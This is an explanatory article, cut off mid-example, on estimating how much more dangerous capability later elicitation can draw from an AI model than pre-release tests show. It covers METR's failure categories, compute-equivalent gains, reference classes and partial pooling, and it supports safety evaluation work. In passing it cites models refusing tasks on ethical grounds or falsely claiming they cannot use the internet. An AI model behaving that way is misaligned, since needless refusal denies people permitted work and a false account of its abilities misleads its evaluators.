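# Reference classes and distribution shapes for estimating unelicited AI capability

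## What a capability test can miss and why past gains are used to estimate it

Unelicited capability is ability that an AI model has but that testers have not yet drawn out. Before a powerful model is released, developers and outside testers try it on sets of tasks, partly to learn whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The score depends on the model and on the testers' prompts, the tools they connected, and the time they spent. Other people may later get more out of the same model, and a developer deciding whether to release it needs some idea of how much more. No test can settle that in advance, but one way to estimate it is to collect the gains that earlier models made after training or release and treat the new model as another case of the same kind.

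Suppose testers give a language model a programming task through a program that lets it run commands and read the results. The model submits its answer without checking it, with most of its text allowance unused. The code has a bug, so the testers record a failure. An engineer later adds two lines to the surrounding program that show the model its remaining allowance and remind it to check its answer before submitting. On the next attempt, the model runs the code, fixes the bug and passes, although its weights, the numbers set by training, have not changed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, lists this kind of premature submission as an easily fixable failure in its March 2024 elicitation guidelines.

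Better elicitation can improve performance across many tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, cites two security researchers, Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold. Their techniques included giving the model tools and having it reason in writing before it answered.

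Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show what it can do. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary rulebook that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, uses the term for technical work that systematically enhances a model so that testers can measure the full range of capability it is likely to attain. Shah and colleagues define the goal of elicitation as finding the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of work.

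The usual means are post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its initial training at a small fraction of that training's cost. The term comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). Examples include a better prompt, a web browser, and a routine that generates a hundred answers and submits the most promising. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on selected examples, also counts. It changes the weights, but in the cases Davidson and colleagues examined, it typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original run. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, like the program in the example above.

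Headroom is the capability that a model has not shown in testing but could show with further elicitation. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a measured dangerous capability is only a lower bound. To allow for headroom, a developer can keep a safety margin (or safety buffer) by starting protective measures at a score below the one it considers dangerous. Some company policies already include such a margin.

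### Which failures later effort removes

METR's guidelines describe how to guess at headroom from a model's failures. The evaluator first does some basic elicitation, then reads the records of failed runs and sorts the failures by cause into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs.

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a small amount of training data or a modest change to the scaffold removes it, and the same fix works on nearly every other task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or say that, as a language model, it cannot use the internet when it can. These mistakes recur, mostly in the same direction, and an attentive reader can spot them without expert knowledge. Later effort will almost certainly remove them, so METR has evaluators fix them during the test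 or count the run as a success.

Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or lose track of something it read earlier in a long task. Evaluators try to reduce these failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but they don't correct the ones that occur in the final test. Later work may or may not remove them, because the cause could be the model or a scaffold that still needs improvement, and a failed run can look the same in both cases.

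Trade-offs are easy to fix for any particular task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of its allowance before it finishes. If it checks less, it will finish but make more mistakes on other work. METR lets evaluators either patch trade-offs during the test or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks and accept what remains. How many can be fixed later depends on who does the work. A company improving a general product has to accept the side effects, but someone who wants the model for a single purpose doesn't, and so can fix most trade-offs.

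METR called these recommendations informed guesses. It had not run a full evaluation using the method or confirmed by experiment that the categories form natural clusters. In its wider evaluation guide, METR also acknowledges that the procedure may still underestimate a model, since an easily fixable limitation does not always show up as a specific failure. Even after a careful evaluator has repaired every spurious failure, the hard cases remain, namely trade-offs and real failures that turn out to have a fix nobody knew at the time. Reading transcripts is a poor way to estimate how many real failures will turn out to be fixable.

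### Three gains that are easy to confuse

"The gain from elicitation" can mean the gain from one enhancement, the total gain of one fixed model by a given date, or the gain still left after the evaluator's own elicitation, and these can differ greatly in size.

Most published figures are for one enhancement at a time. Davidson and colleagues converted such results from research papers into compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Most techniques had gains above 5, and many above 20. Each figure compares a model that has the technique with one that lacks it, and the comparison model is often weak. For example, one team fine-tuned models on programming puzzles the models had written themselves, then compared them with models that had no fine-tuning for programming. Davidson and colleagues note that the improvement over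 a stronger baseline would be smaller.

The total gain of a fixed model is the improvement from using all the enhancements available by some date together, which is not simply the sum of their individual gains. When DeepMind researchers added six techniques in turn to a version of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. Davidson and colleagues suspect that enhancements aimed at the same task bring diminishing returns, and found few studies that report both individual and combined results. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel examined how such gains develop over time, with risk assessment as one intended use. They presented the write-up as context for upcoming experiments and warned that it contains a lot of guesswork.

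Only the gain left after the evaluator's own elicitation is headroom. Write C₀ for the score of the model in its starting form, C_test for the score the evaluator reports, and C(t) for the best score that anyone has obtained from the same model by time t. Then:

- total gain: G(t) = C(t) − C₀
- the evaluator's own gain: E = C_test − C₀
- headroom: H(t) = C(t) − C_test = G(t) − E

A large total gain is therefore compatible with little headroom, if the evaluator has already captured most of it. (Where the gains are factors, as compute-equivalent gains are, division takes the place of subtraction.)

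METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming exercises, server repairs and estimation questions. In a simple scaffold, the raw model from initial training succeeded on 5% of them. OpenAI's June 2023 release, built on the same raw model, reached 30% in the same scaffold. METR then improved the scaffold over several versions, the last of which reached 38%. That version had better tools and generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one.

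An evaluator who had tested only the raw model would have missed at least 33 percentage points. One who had tested the June 2023 release in the simple scaffold would have missed about 8, a difference too small to be statistically significant on this set of tasks. The experiment can't show how much METR itself was still missing at the end of its work, because nobody had yet tried to go further. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic improvement is hard once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to act as an agent, though it still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

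The experiment covers one model from 2023, and its estimates could be too high or too low. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably inflates the first step. In the other direction, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted interface, and it did not try several obvious techniques. Headroom also depends on how the model is tested. Two publicly available agent designs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so an evaluator who had picked either would have left more headroom.

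All this makes the published figures hard to use. One of the largest in the collection of Davidson and colleagues, a factor of more than 3,900, is for teaching a model to follow instructions, measured by how often human judges preferred its answers. The training also aimed at those preferences, so the figure overstates the technique's benefit. More importantly, developers now routinely do this training before anyone tests the model, so adding the factor to a current model's score would count the gain twice. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) leaves standard post-training out of its account of later gains. A figure for a single enhancement can also be too low as an estimate of headroom, since several new techniques may arrive after the test.

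### From past gains to a probability

In principle, testers could shrink headroom by trying harder, but Shah and colleagues point out that there is always some way to improve the score, so there is no clear place to stop. A cautious developer might put in more effort, weighted by quality, than any likely attacker would. Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and they leave the appropriate amount as "an open question". METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. It accepts that this rules out little, because if another team tried a hundred strategies, one might bring a large gain within a week.

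Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI doubt that a developer can anticipate everything that later users will get out of a model. They describe developers as moving from asking what a model is capable of to asking what an actor with given resources could elicit from it over a given period. A developer can reasonably answer the second question with a probability, and can estimate that probability from past gains in four steps.

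1. Choose past gains that are comparable to the present case. Together they form the reference class.
2. Choose a unit in which to express them all.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the gains.
4. Read off the chance that headroom will carry the model across a danger threshold within a stated time. With T for the threshold, this is the probability that H(t) is at least T − C_test.

In an invented example, evaluators measure a model by the length of task it can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. A new model scores two hours, and its developer has set the danger threshold at eight hours, four times as long. Of twenty earlier models that seem comparable, three improved at least fourfold in the year after their evaluations ended, so the raw estimate that the new model will do the same is 3 in 20, or 15%. A distribution fitted to the twenty gains would smooth that estimate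 and also give a probability for a tenfold gain, even if none of the twenty models achieved one. If all three large gains came from the eight models that evaluators tested without tuning, and the new model has already been thoroughly tuned, the other twelve may be a better comparison. None of those twelve improved fourfold, but that does not mean the risk is zero, and the estimate then depends heavily on the shape of the distribution.

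METR's example evaluation protocol (2024) is a precedent for this procedure. A laboratory runs its model on the tasks, combines the results into one score, adjusts that score for further scaling or for "n months of elicitation effort", and compares the adjusted score with its thresholds. METR could cite only rough estimates from the GPT-4 experiment for the size of the adjustment. European rules also leave room for this reasoning. Developers who sign the Code of Practice commit to keeping a safety margin that accounts for capability improvements after the assessment and for potential limitations of the assessment itself. The Code gives under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments as examples of such limitations.

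The ideal data for the first step would be direct records of headroom. METR has suggested producing them by having a second team try to beat the evaluator's score, or by measuring the model again later and comparing the result with the evaluator's projection. Research papers on individual techniques are a substitute, but anyone who uses them has to correct for what the evaluator had already done. Goemans and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that it was still difficult to base safety decisions on forecasts of this kind. They thought the most promising forecasts were of gains from extra computation at the time of answering, for which regular scaling relationships are beginning to emerge. They considered gains from scaffolds and tools harder to extrapolate, though researchers can still measure what past enhancements have added.

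## The units in which a gain is measured

An analyst has to choose a unit for past gains before asking which probability distribution fits them, because changing the unit changes the distribution's shape. Suppose three enhancements add 4, 8 and 16 percentage points to a model's score on a mathematics test. The analyst could instead measure each gain by the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to add as many points. On one such test, described below, the factors would be about 3, 8 and 69. The largest gain is four times the smallest in points but 24 times the smallest in compute.

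Changing the units also changes the shape of the whole distribution. On that test, if the gains in points follow a normal distribution, the compute factors follow a lognormal one, which has a long right-hand tail. If the gains in points follow an exponential distribution, the compute factors follow a Pareto (power-law) distribution, under which extreme values are far more common. Gains in points are also capped, because no score can exceed 100%, while compute factors have no cap. Two analysts with the same data can therefore disagree about how often extreme gains occur because they used different units.

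### Percentage points and log-odds

Percentage points are the easiest unit to read, but a point does not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, the rise from 5% to 30% was about three times as large in points as the later rise from 30% to 38%.

In log-odds the ratio is about six. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

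- 5%: ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944
- 30%: ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847
- 38%: ln(0.38/0.62) = −0.490

The first gain is therefore 2.10 and the second 0.36. Two other common ways of describing the same results give different ratios again.

| Unit | 5% to 30% | 30% to 38% | First gain divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Log-odds | 2.10 | 0.36 | 5.9 |
| Factor by which the success rate grew | 6.0 | 1.27 | 4.7 |
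| Share of failures removed | 26% | 11% | 2.3 |

The main argument for log-odds is that the first successes on a task often matter more than later ones. METR agreed in its example evaluation protocol that a rise from 0% to 10% should count for more than a rise from 70% to 80%. In log-odds, a rise from 1% to 11% is a gain of 2.50, while a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.54. But METR averaged plain success rates in its score because its tasks were mostly routine steps that a dangerous agent would have to complete reliably, dozens in a row. An agent that managed each step one time in ten would almost certainly fail to complete the sequence. The argument for log-odds is stronger where one success in many attempts would be enough to cause harm.

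Log-odds also magnify measurement error near zero. METR put the raw model's score at 5%, give or take 2 points. If the true score was 3% or 7%, the gain to 30% was 27 or 23 points, a small difference, but in log-odds it was 2.63 or 1.74. A model that fails every task has no finite log-odds, so an analyst has to drop such cases or adjust them by an arbitrary rule.

### Calculating compute-equivalent gain

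Neither unit solves the problem of comparing different tests. Ten points on a school mathematics test and ten points on a hacking test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues chose training compute as a common currency, because more of it improves performance on most tests. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its score p without the enhancement.
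2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their cases concerns verifiers, models that rate candidate solutions to a mathematics problem so the system can submit the best one. Developers can train a verifier only on whether each final answer was correct. Under process supervision, people check every step of the reasoning, and the verifier learns from their judgments. Switching to process supervision added about 8 points to a score of 52%. A larger model, with roughly 200 times the training compute and a verifier trained only on final answers, scored 72%, 20 points more than the smaller model with the same kind of verifier.

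Davidson and colleagues assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. On that assumption, 8 points correspond to 8/20 of the logarithmic distance between C and 200C:

C′/C = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

More generally, if multiplying compute by R adds S points, an enhancement that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain of R^(g/S). Because g is in the exponent, a small error in measuring it becomes a larger error in the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 7 points would have given a factor of about 6, and a gain of 9 points a factor of about 11.

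The straight line can hold only over part of the range, since scores stop at 100%. Eli Lifland and Joel Becker, writing with Simeon Campos, fitted an S-shaped curve to models' scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On their curve, multiplying compute by ten adds about 1.16 to the log-odds. A rise from 50% to 55% therefore corresponds to about 1.5 times the compute, and a rise from 90% to 95% corresponds to about 4.4 times.

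### Why many values are only lower bounds

Davidson and colleagues estimated most of the published values by finding a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it, because few papers test enough model sizes to fit a curve of score against compute. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier outscored a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was more than 26. It could be 30 or 3,000, because nobody had published a result for a still larger model without a verifier. Statisticians call a value like this, known only to lie above or below some bound, a censored observation.

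The bounds depend as much on which models researchers had available as on the enhancements. Prompts that contain solved examples also have a bound of 26, because that comparison used GPT-3 models of nearly the same two sizes. An analyst who treated these bounds as exact measurements would find clusters of gains that result only from the model sizes in a family.

A bound can also be too high, because the method assumes that the larger model used its compute well, and some larger models did not. Davidson and colleagues first put the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, at more than 9 on many benchmarks. Those figures came from PaLM, a Google model family whose largest member was trained on too little text for its size. When they repeated the estimate with a different model family on eight other datasets, seven of the values fell between 1.2 and 2.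 The new datasets also involved less mathematics, so PaLM's training explains only part of the difference. They also kept the highest value from each benchmark unless they had a specific reason to reject it.

### Where the unit breaks down

Eli and Joel built their forecast on compute-equivalent gain but concluded that it has serious flaws. The first is that the value becomes enormous when extra compute barely improves performance. If 200 times the compute had added 5 points instead of 20 in the process-supervision example, the same 8-point improvement would count as a factor of about 4,800. If the extra compute had added only 2 points, the factor would be 1.6 billion.

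Something like this happened with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text. Davidson and colleagues used a straight-line fit to estimate the joint gain from the fine-tuning and from majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. They estimated a gain of 6 on a set of school mathematics problems and 1.2 million on a harder set. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line fit was the cause. Eli and Joel allow that very large values may sometimes be real. Enhancements may help most with skills that language models otherwise lack, such as planning over long periods, which would be a reason to expect a long right-hand tail.

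When larger models do worse, no amount of compute reaches the enhanced score, so the gain is infinite by definition. A fitted line can still give a finite gain. On Aqua, the eighth dataset in the repeat estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, a model with 175 billion parameters scored below one with 52 billion. The formula gave a gain of 0.05, as if the technique were harmful, although it had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. There is also no sensible C′ to estimate for some tasks that need tools. For example, a model with no internet connection cannot complete a task that requires acting online, however much compute went into its training.

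Eli and Joel's last objection concerns long periods. It is fairly clear what training the same model with three or ten times the compute would mean, but not with a million times the compute. If developers may change nothing except the number of chips, the old training method will soon work badly, and every enhancement will look huge by comparison. If they may adjust the method but not use new "fundamental algorithms", someone has to decide which algorithms are fundamental. A rising compute-equivalent gain can therefore partly reflect the old method working worse at larger scales.

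Effective compute, which counts both training computation and improvements in algorithms, has similar difficulties. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses it as a single scale. The paper acknowledges that a single scale cannot capture progress that differs between small and large models, or a tendency for the compute required by old capabilities to fall faster than new capabilities appear. It still considers the measure useful enough to apply, and notes that major AI laboratories use it in planning.

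Experiments on training methods show that a gain can depend heavily on the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers therefore treat compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), and any single figure as its value at one point. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that need large amounts of compute. These results are about training methods, and the dependence on scale may be weaker or stronger for enhancements added after training. Davidson and colleagues observed that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger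 models more, so they avoided extrapolating their values to larger models.

### Task length as a unit

METR's protocol avoids compute and scores a model by task length in human working time. It sorts tasks into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Level L holds tasks that take a person between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, so level 0 covers 1 to 4 minutes and level 3 covers roughly 1 to 4 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the seven averages to get a total L, and converts the total into a horizon in hours:

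H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's sample profiles, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0% of the tasks at levels 0 to 6. These rates sum to 3.34 levels, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised the rate at level 3 from 50% to 80% and the rate at level 4 from 10% to 30%, the total would rise by half a level. Each full level quadruples the horizon, so half a level doubles it (4^0.5 = 2), in this case to about 3.4 hours.

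Half a level is also an average improvement of about 7 percentage points across the seven levels. Adding percentage points to the success rate therefore multiplies the horizon, as it does compute-equivalent gain, so each equal step in success rate adds more hours than the last and stretches the tail of the distribution. An analyst can avoid this stretching by recording gains in levels.

METR wanted an evenly spaced measure, so that a developer could state a safety margin in its units and forecast how the score would respond to more elicitation. The 2024 version was not yet reliable enough for this. METR had not tested experimentally whether the score rises smoothly with compute, and it acknowledged that human working time is not a great measure of how hard a task is for a model. The top two levels contained only one or two tasks, and the highest possible score was 273 hours. METR also warned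 evaluators to distrust the score of an agent that does poorly on short tasks but succeeds on some month-long ones, since a total can obscure such an unusual pattern.

### Raw scores or a shared scale

Given the flaws of compute-equivalent gain, Eli and Joel tentatively recommend that later work forecast raw performance, especially over long periods. They see some value in using compute-equivalent gain for small changes. If a developer has defined its danger threshold as a score on a particular test, forecasters can predict that score directly, without any assumption about compute.

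A forecast in raw scores needs a history of gains on the same test, and enough past cases are hard to find because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A developer with a new test of dangerous capabilities will usually have to use evidence from other tests, which requires a shared unit. Eli and Joel had to do the same. Their figures for WebGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to use a web browser, were above 15 on one set of questions and above 220 on another. They chose 20 for question answering, judged that browsing helps with about two of five broad kinds of task, and recorded a gain of 8 for the "average task", which they describe as ill-defined.

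Capability indices offer a shared unit that does not depend on compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (not compute, as it was above), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ converts log-odds back into a rate between 0 and 1, so the log-odds of a score are α(C − D), and a gain in capability equals the gain in log-odds divided by α. If α is 2, raising the log-odds by 1 adds half a unit of capability. The index is in effect a log-odds scale that corrects for differences between tests, and it stays finite on a benchmark where extra training compute brings no improvement.

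The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which by then meant the length of task a model completes at a fixed success rate.

Converting the index into compute reintroduces much of the earlier uncertainty. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone add between 0.1 and 0.5 units of capability a year. Expressed as savings in training compute, the estimate ranges from no saving to a factor of 50. The conversion depends on how fast capability rises with compute, which they could estimate from only three families of Llama models.

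A gain can also be stated as months of ordinary progress. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, a scaffold raised the compute efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%. That efficiency gain equals 1.4 months of the trend, though the 95% interval for the factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain. Months are easy to understand, but the size of the gain a month represents changes with the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. A gain of 0.2 units therefore equals almost seven months of progress at the earlier pace and three and a half at the later one.

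For headroom, the main weakness of the indices is their data. Ho and colleagues left out models with scaffolds built for a particular benchmark, partly because such results would overstate a model's general capability, but gains from these scaffolds are among those needed to study elicitation. Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark results for a general score, whereas a paper on a new technique may report one or two. Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index is closer to what a safety test needs, since it includes many benchmarks that the general index omits.

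An evaluator could fill this gap by running the same model on several indexed benchmarks before and after elicitation. Until many such pairs exist, the largest collection of past gains is in compute-equivalent terms. Taking the logarithm of each factor makes the collection easier to use, because a doubtful value of 1.2 million then counts as about six orders of magnitude and no longer dominates the average. The logarithm does not correct the value, which may still come from a benchmark on which compute hardly helped.

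## The reference class problem and partial pooling

Even after an analyst has expressed past gains in one unit, the estimate depends on which gains they count. In the invented example of twenty earlier models, the chance of a fourfold gain was 15% across all twenty but zero among the twelve that evaluators had tuned. A new, thoroughly tuned model belongs to both groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. It has no general solution, but a statistical method called partial pooling lets an analyst use a narrow group and a broad one together.

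### One case, many classes

John Venn described the reference class problem in 1866. Any single thing has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and an event may be common in one class and rare in another. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a life insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No one else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to use a class of people who differ from her, and the death rate in that class depends on which differences the insurer allows.

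Sensible reference classes can give very different estimates for the same case. In a legal puzzle that Roth and Tolbert retell, almost everyone at a rodeo got in without paying, but nine of the ten boy scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 10% if he is treated as a scout, 33% if he is treated as a Canadian, and close to 100% if he is treated only as one of the crowd.

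AI developers can easily end up in the same position. Suppose a developer is testing a heavily tuned new model on hacking tasks. If heavily tuned models have usually gained little, hacking scores have usually gained a lot, and no past case involves a heavily tuned model tested on hacking, the record supports both a low and a high estimate.

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule favours the twelve tuned models over all twenty if twelve cases are enough to be reliable, which they may not be. If the true chance of a fourfold gain were 15%, twelve models would still show no such gain about one time in seven. The rule also gives no answer for Alfred, because neither the scouts nor the Canadians are a subset of the other. Reichenbach thought the only remedy in such cases was to collect data on the overlap.

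Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* defends the preference for narrow classes by appealing to accuracy. It proves that always using the most specific frequency available gives the best results under every proper scoring rule, meaning any way of scoring forecasts that rewards honest probabilities. But the proof assumes exact knowledge of the relevant frequencies, which nobody has for a class of three or twelve models.

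In "The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too" (2007), Alan Hájek argued that every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions has its own version of the problem. Many philosophers had treated it as a flaw in frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within a class. Hájek's partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. A fourfold gain then has one probability given heavy tuning and another given a hacking test, and the two do not contradict each other. Hájek conceded that this does not settle which probability a person should act on, so a developer deciding whether to approve a release still has to choose one.

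Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes easier when forecasters make many predictions. Suppose two forecasters make predictions for the same 200 pairs of models and tasks. On 50 of the pairs, one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a large gain and the other gives 40%. Those 50 pairs form a reference class. If 18 of them (36%) show a large gain, the first forecaster was wrong about that class and has to revise. Two forecasters who keep making such corrections cannot keep disagreeing widely about a large share of cases. But the problem remains for a single prediction, and a decision about releasing one new model is much closer to that case.

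### Reference class forecasting

Forecasters in other fields have long worked with imperfect reference classes. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about the outcomes of similar cases. They argued that people, including experts, rely too heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty.

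Their correction moves a forecaster's first guess toward the average of the class. For example, a publisher who likes a manuscript expects it to sell 12,000 copies, although books of its type sell 4,000 on average. Shown two manuscripts, the publisher can pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and keep that share of the distance from the average:

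4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

If the publisher could do no better than chance, the best guess would be 4,000 for every book. Similarly, when an evaluator reads a model's failed runs and concludes that little headroom remains, that judgment deserves weight only to the extent that such judgments have been right before.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the first practical use of reference class forecasting, in transport planning. A planner estimates a new project's outcome from those of similar past projects, much as an evaluator would estimate a new model's gain from past gains. Flyvbjerg illustrates the benefit with Kahneman's story about his team, which was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked the team's expert about comparable teams, he recalled that about 40% had given up and the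 rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

The UK Department for Transport applies the method to budgets. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the department has planners increase their cost estimates by a percentage based on past overruns. For a road, the increase is 15% if the department accepts an even chance of going over budget, and 32% if it accepts only a one-in-five chance. An AI developer could similarly set a safety margin by choosing an acceptable risk and reading the margin off the distribution of past gains.

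To have an even chance of staying within budget, a planner must add 15% to the estimated cost of a road and 40% to that of a railway. A guided busway is partly like both, so a planner with an estimate of £100 million could defend a budget of either £115 million or £140 million.

### Choosing the class to suit the answer

A planner who wants the busway built has an obvious reason to choose roads as its reference class. Yudkowsky (2005) raised a similar concern in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, during an email debate about when advanced AI would arrive. He argued that the "outside view", forecasting from similar cases, needs data that are close to independent draws from one distribution. He considered anything looser an analogy, and said people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the result should be. Hanson (2005) replied under the same title that useful comparisons do not need such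 a strong condition.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the term "outside view" and guesses that only about 20% of its uses involve a reference class. The rest refer to intuition, deference to experts or a feeling that an idea sounds too strange, and the label gives all of these the good reputation of reference class forecasting. Kokotajlo still recommends reference classes, but requires them to have more cases and closer similarity than analogies.

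Elicitation gains come closer to that standard than the arrival of advanced AI does, because researchers have measured many of them on broadly similar systems. But the gains are far from independent. Techniques tested on the same model and benchmark share whatever is unusual about that model and benchmark, so twenty such gains may provide little more information than two or three from unrelated projects.

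The incentives also resemble those in transport. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a reference class with small gains, while a critic who wants to delay the release benefits from one with large gains. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's guess at what Flyvbjerg would recommend, which is to try several classes and think harder if their statistics disagree. Checking that classes agree protects somewhat against a convenient choice, though someone can still pick several convenient classes. The British rule protects better because the department that pays for the projects sets the percentages before a planner applies. A regulator could similarly fix the classes for AI models before any developer knows its new model's score.

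### What makes two gains comparable

Whoever chooses the class needs grounds for calling two gains similar. At least five conditions matter:

- Both gains should start from the same base model, or from base models of similar ability, because some techniques help strong models more than weak ones.
- The baselines should be equally strong, since a gain over a weak baseline overstates what remains in a well-tuned model.
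- The teams should have put in similar effort. A weekend of writing prompts is a poor guide to what a funded group could achieve in six months.
- They should have had similar access to the weights. Gains from unrestricted fine-tuning matter most if the developer plans to publish the weights or fears that someone will steal them. They matter less if users can reach the model only through a restricted interface.
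- They should have had similar inference budgets, meaning the computation a model may use while answering. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in twenty independent attempts 64% of the time. If an evaluator allows one attempt and a later team allows twenty and can recognise a correct answer, the score rises by 59 points even if nothing else has changed.

The kind of technique, the type of task and the time since release also matter. A baseline mismatch is especially easy to miss, because a paper may report a precise-looking gain with little detail about how much effort went into improving the comparison model.

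Few past cases will meet all five conditions. If each condition excluded half of the remaining cases, forty cases would shrink to about one. Kahneman and Tversky described the same trade-off for books. An author's earlier titles are the most natural comparison for a new book, but it may well sell more or fewer copies than all of them. All hardcover novels together give a better estimate of the distribution, but many of them have little in common with the new book. They suggested that books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

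### How partial pooling works

Partial pooling removes the need to settle on one class. The textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* explains it with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, from 919 homes. The aim is to estimate the average level in each of 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average, but only two of its homes were measured. Using each county's own average (no pooling) makes counties with few measurements look more extreme than they are. Using the state average for every county (complete pooling) hides the differences that the survey was meant to find.

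Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of cases in the group, σ is the standard deviation of cases within a group, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages around the overall average. The formula weights the group's average and the overall average by the inverse of their error variances, so the one likely to be further off gets less weight. As estimates of the group's true average, the average of its n cases has an error variance of σ²/n, and the overall average has an error variance of τ².

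Partial pooling gives a group with no cases the overall average and leaves a very large group's own average almost unchanged. A group's own data get more than half the weight once its number of cases exceeds σ²/τ², where σ is the standard deviation within groups and τ is the standard deviation between them. In the radon data, σ was 0.76 and τ was 0.33, so a county needed more than five measurements for its own data to outweigh the overall average.

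Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, tested the method on the same data by removing one home at a time and predicting its radon level from the rest. The typical error was 0.84 when ignoring counties (complete pooling), 0.86 with a separate estimate for each county (no pooling) and 0.79 with partial pooling, a modest improvement. When Gelman removed whole counties and predicted their averages, partial pooling reduced the error from 0.50 to 0.40.

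Gelman's model also used the uranium content of each county's soil, so it pulled a county with few measurements toward the level typical of counties with similar soil instead of toward the state average. An analyst of AI gains could use baseline strength and inference budget in the same way. Past cases with weak baselines would then stay in the collection, and the model would estimate how much a weak baseline inflates a gain. This takes more data than a simple average, but less than a separate class for every combination.

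### An example with three gains

Suppose an analyst has three past gains in one domain, say hacking, of 10-fold, 40-fold and 160-fold. Their average on a logarithmic scale is 40-fold. Gains in all domains average 16-fold on the same scale. In base-10 logarithms the two averages are 1.60 and 1.20. Suppose also that σ is 0.7 and τ is 0.3 in these units, so that gains differ much more within a domain than domains differ from one another. Then:

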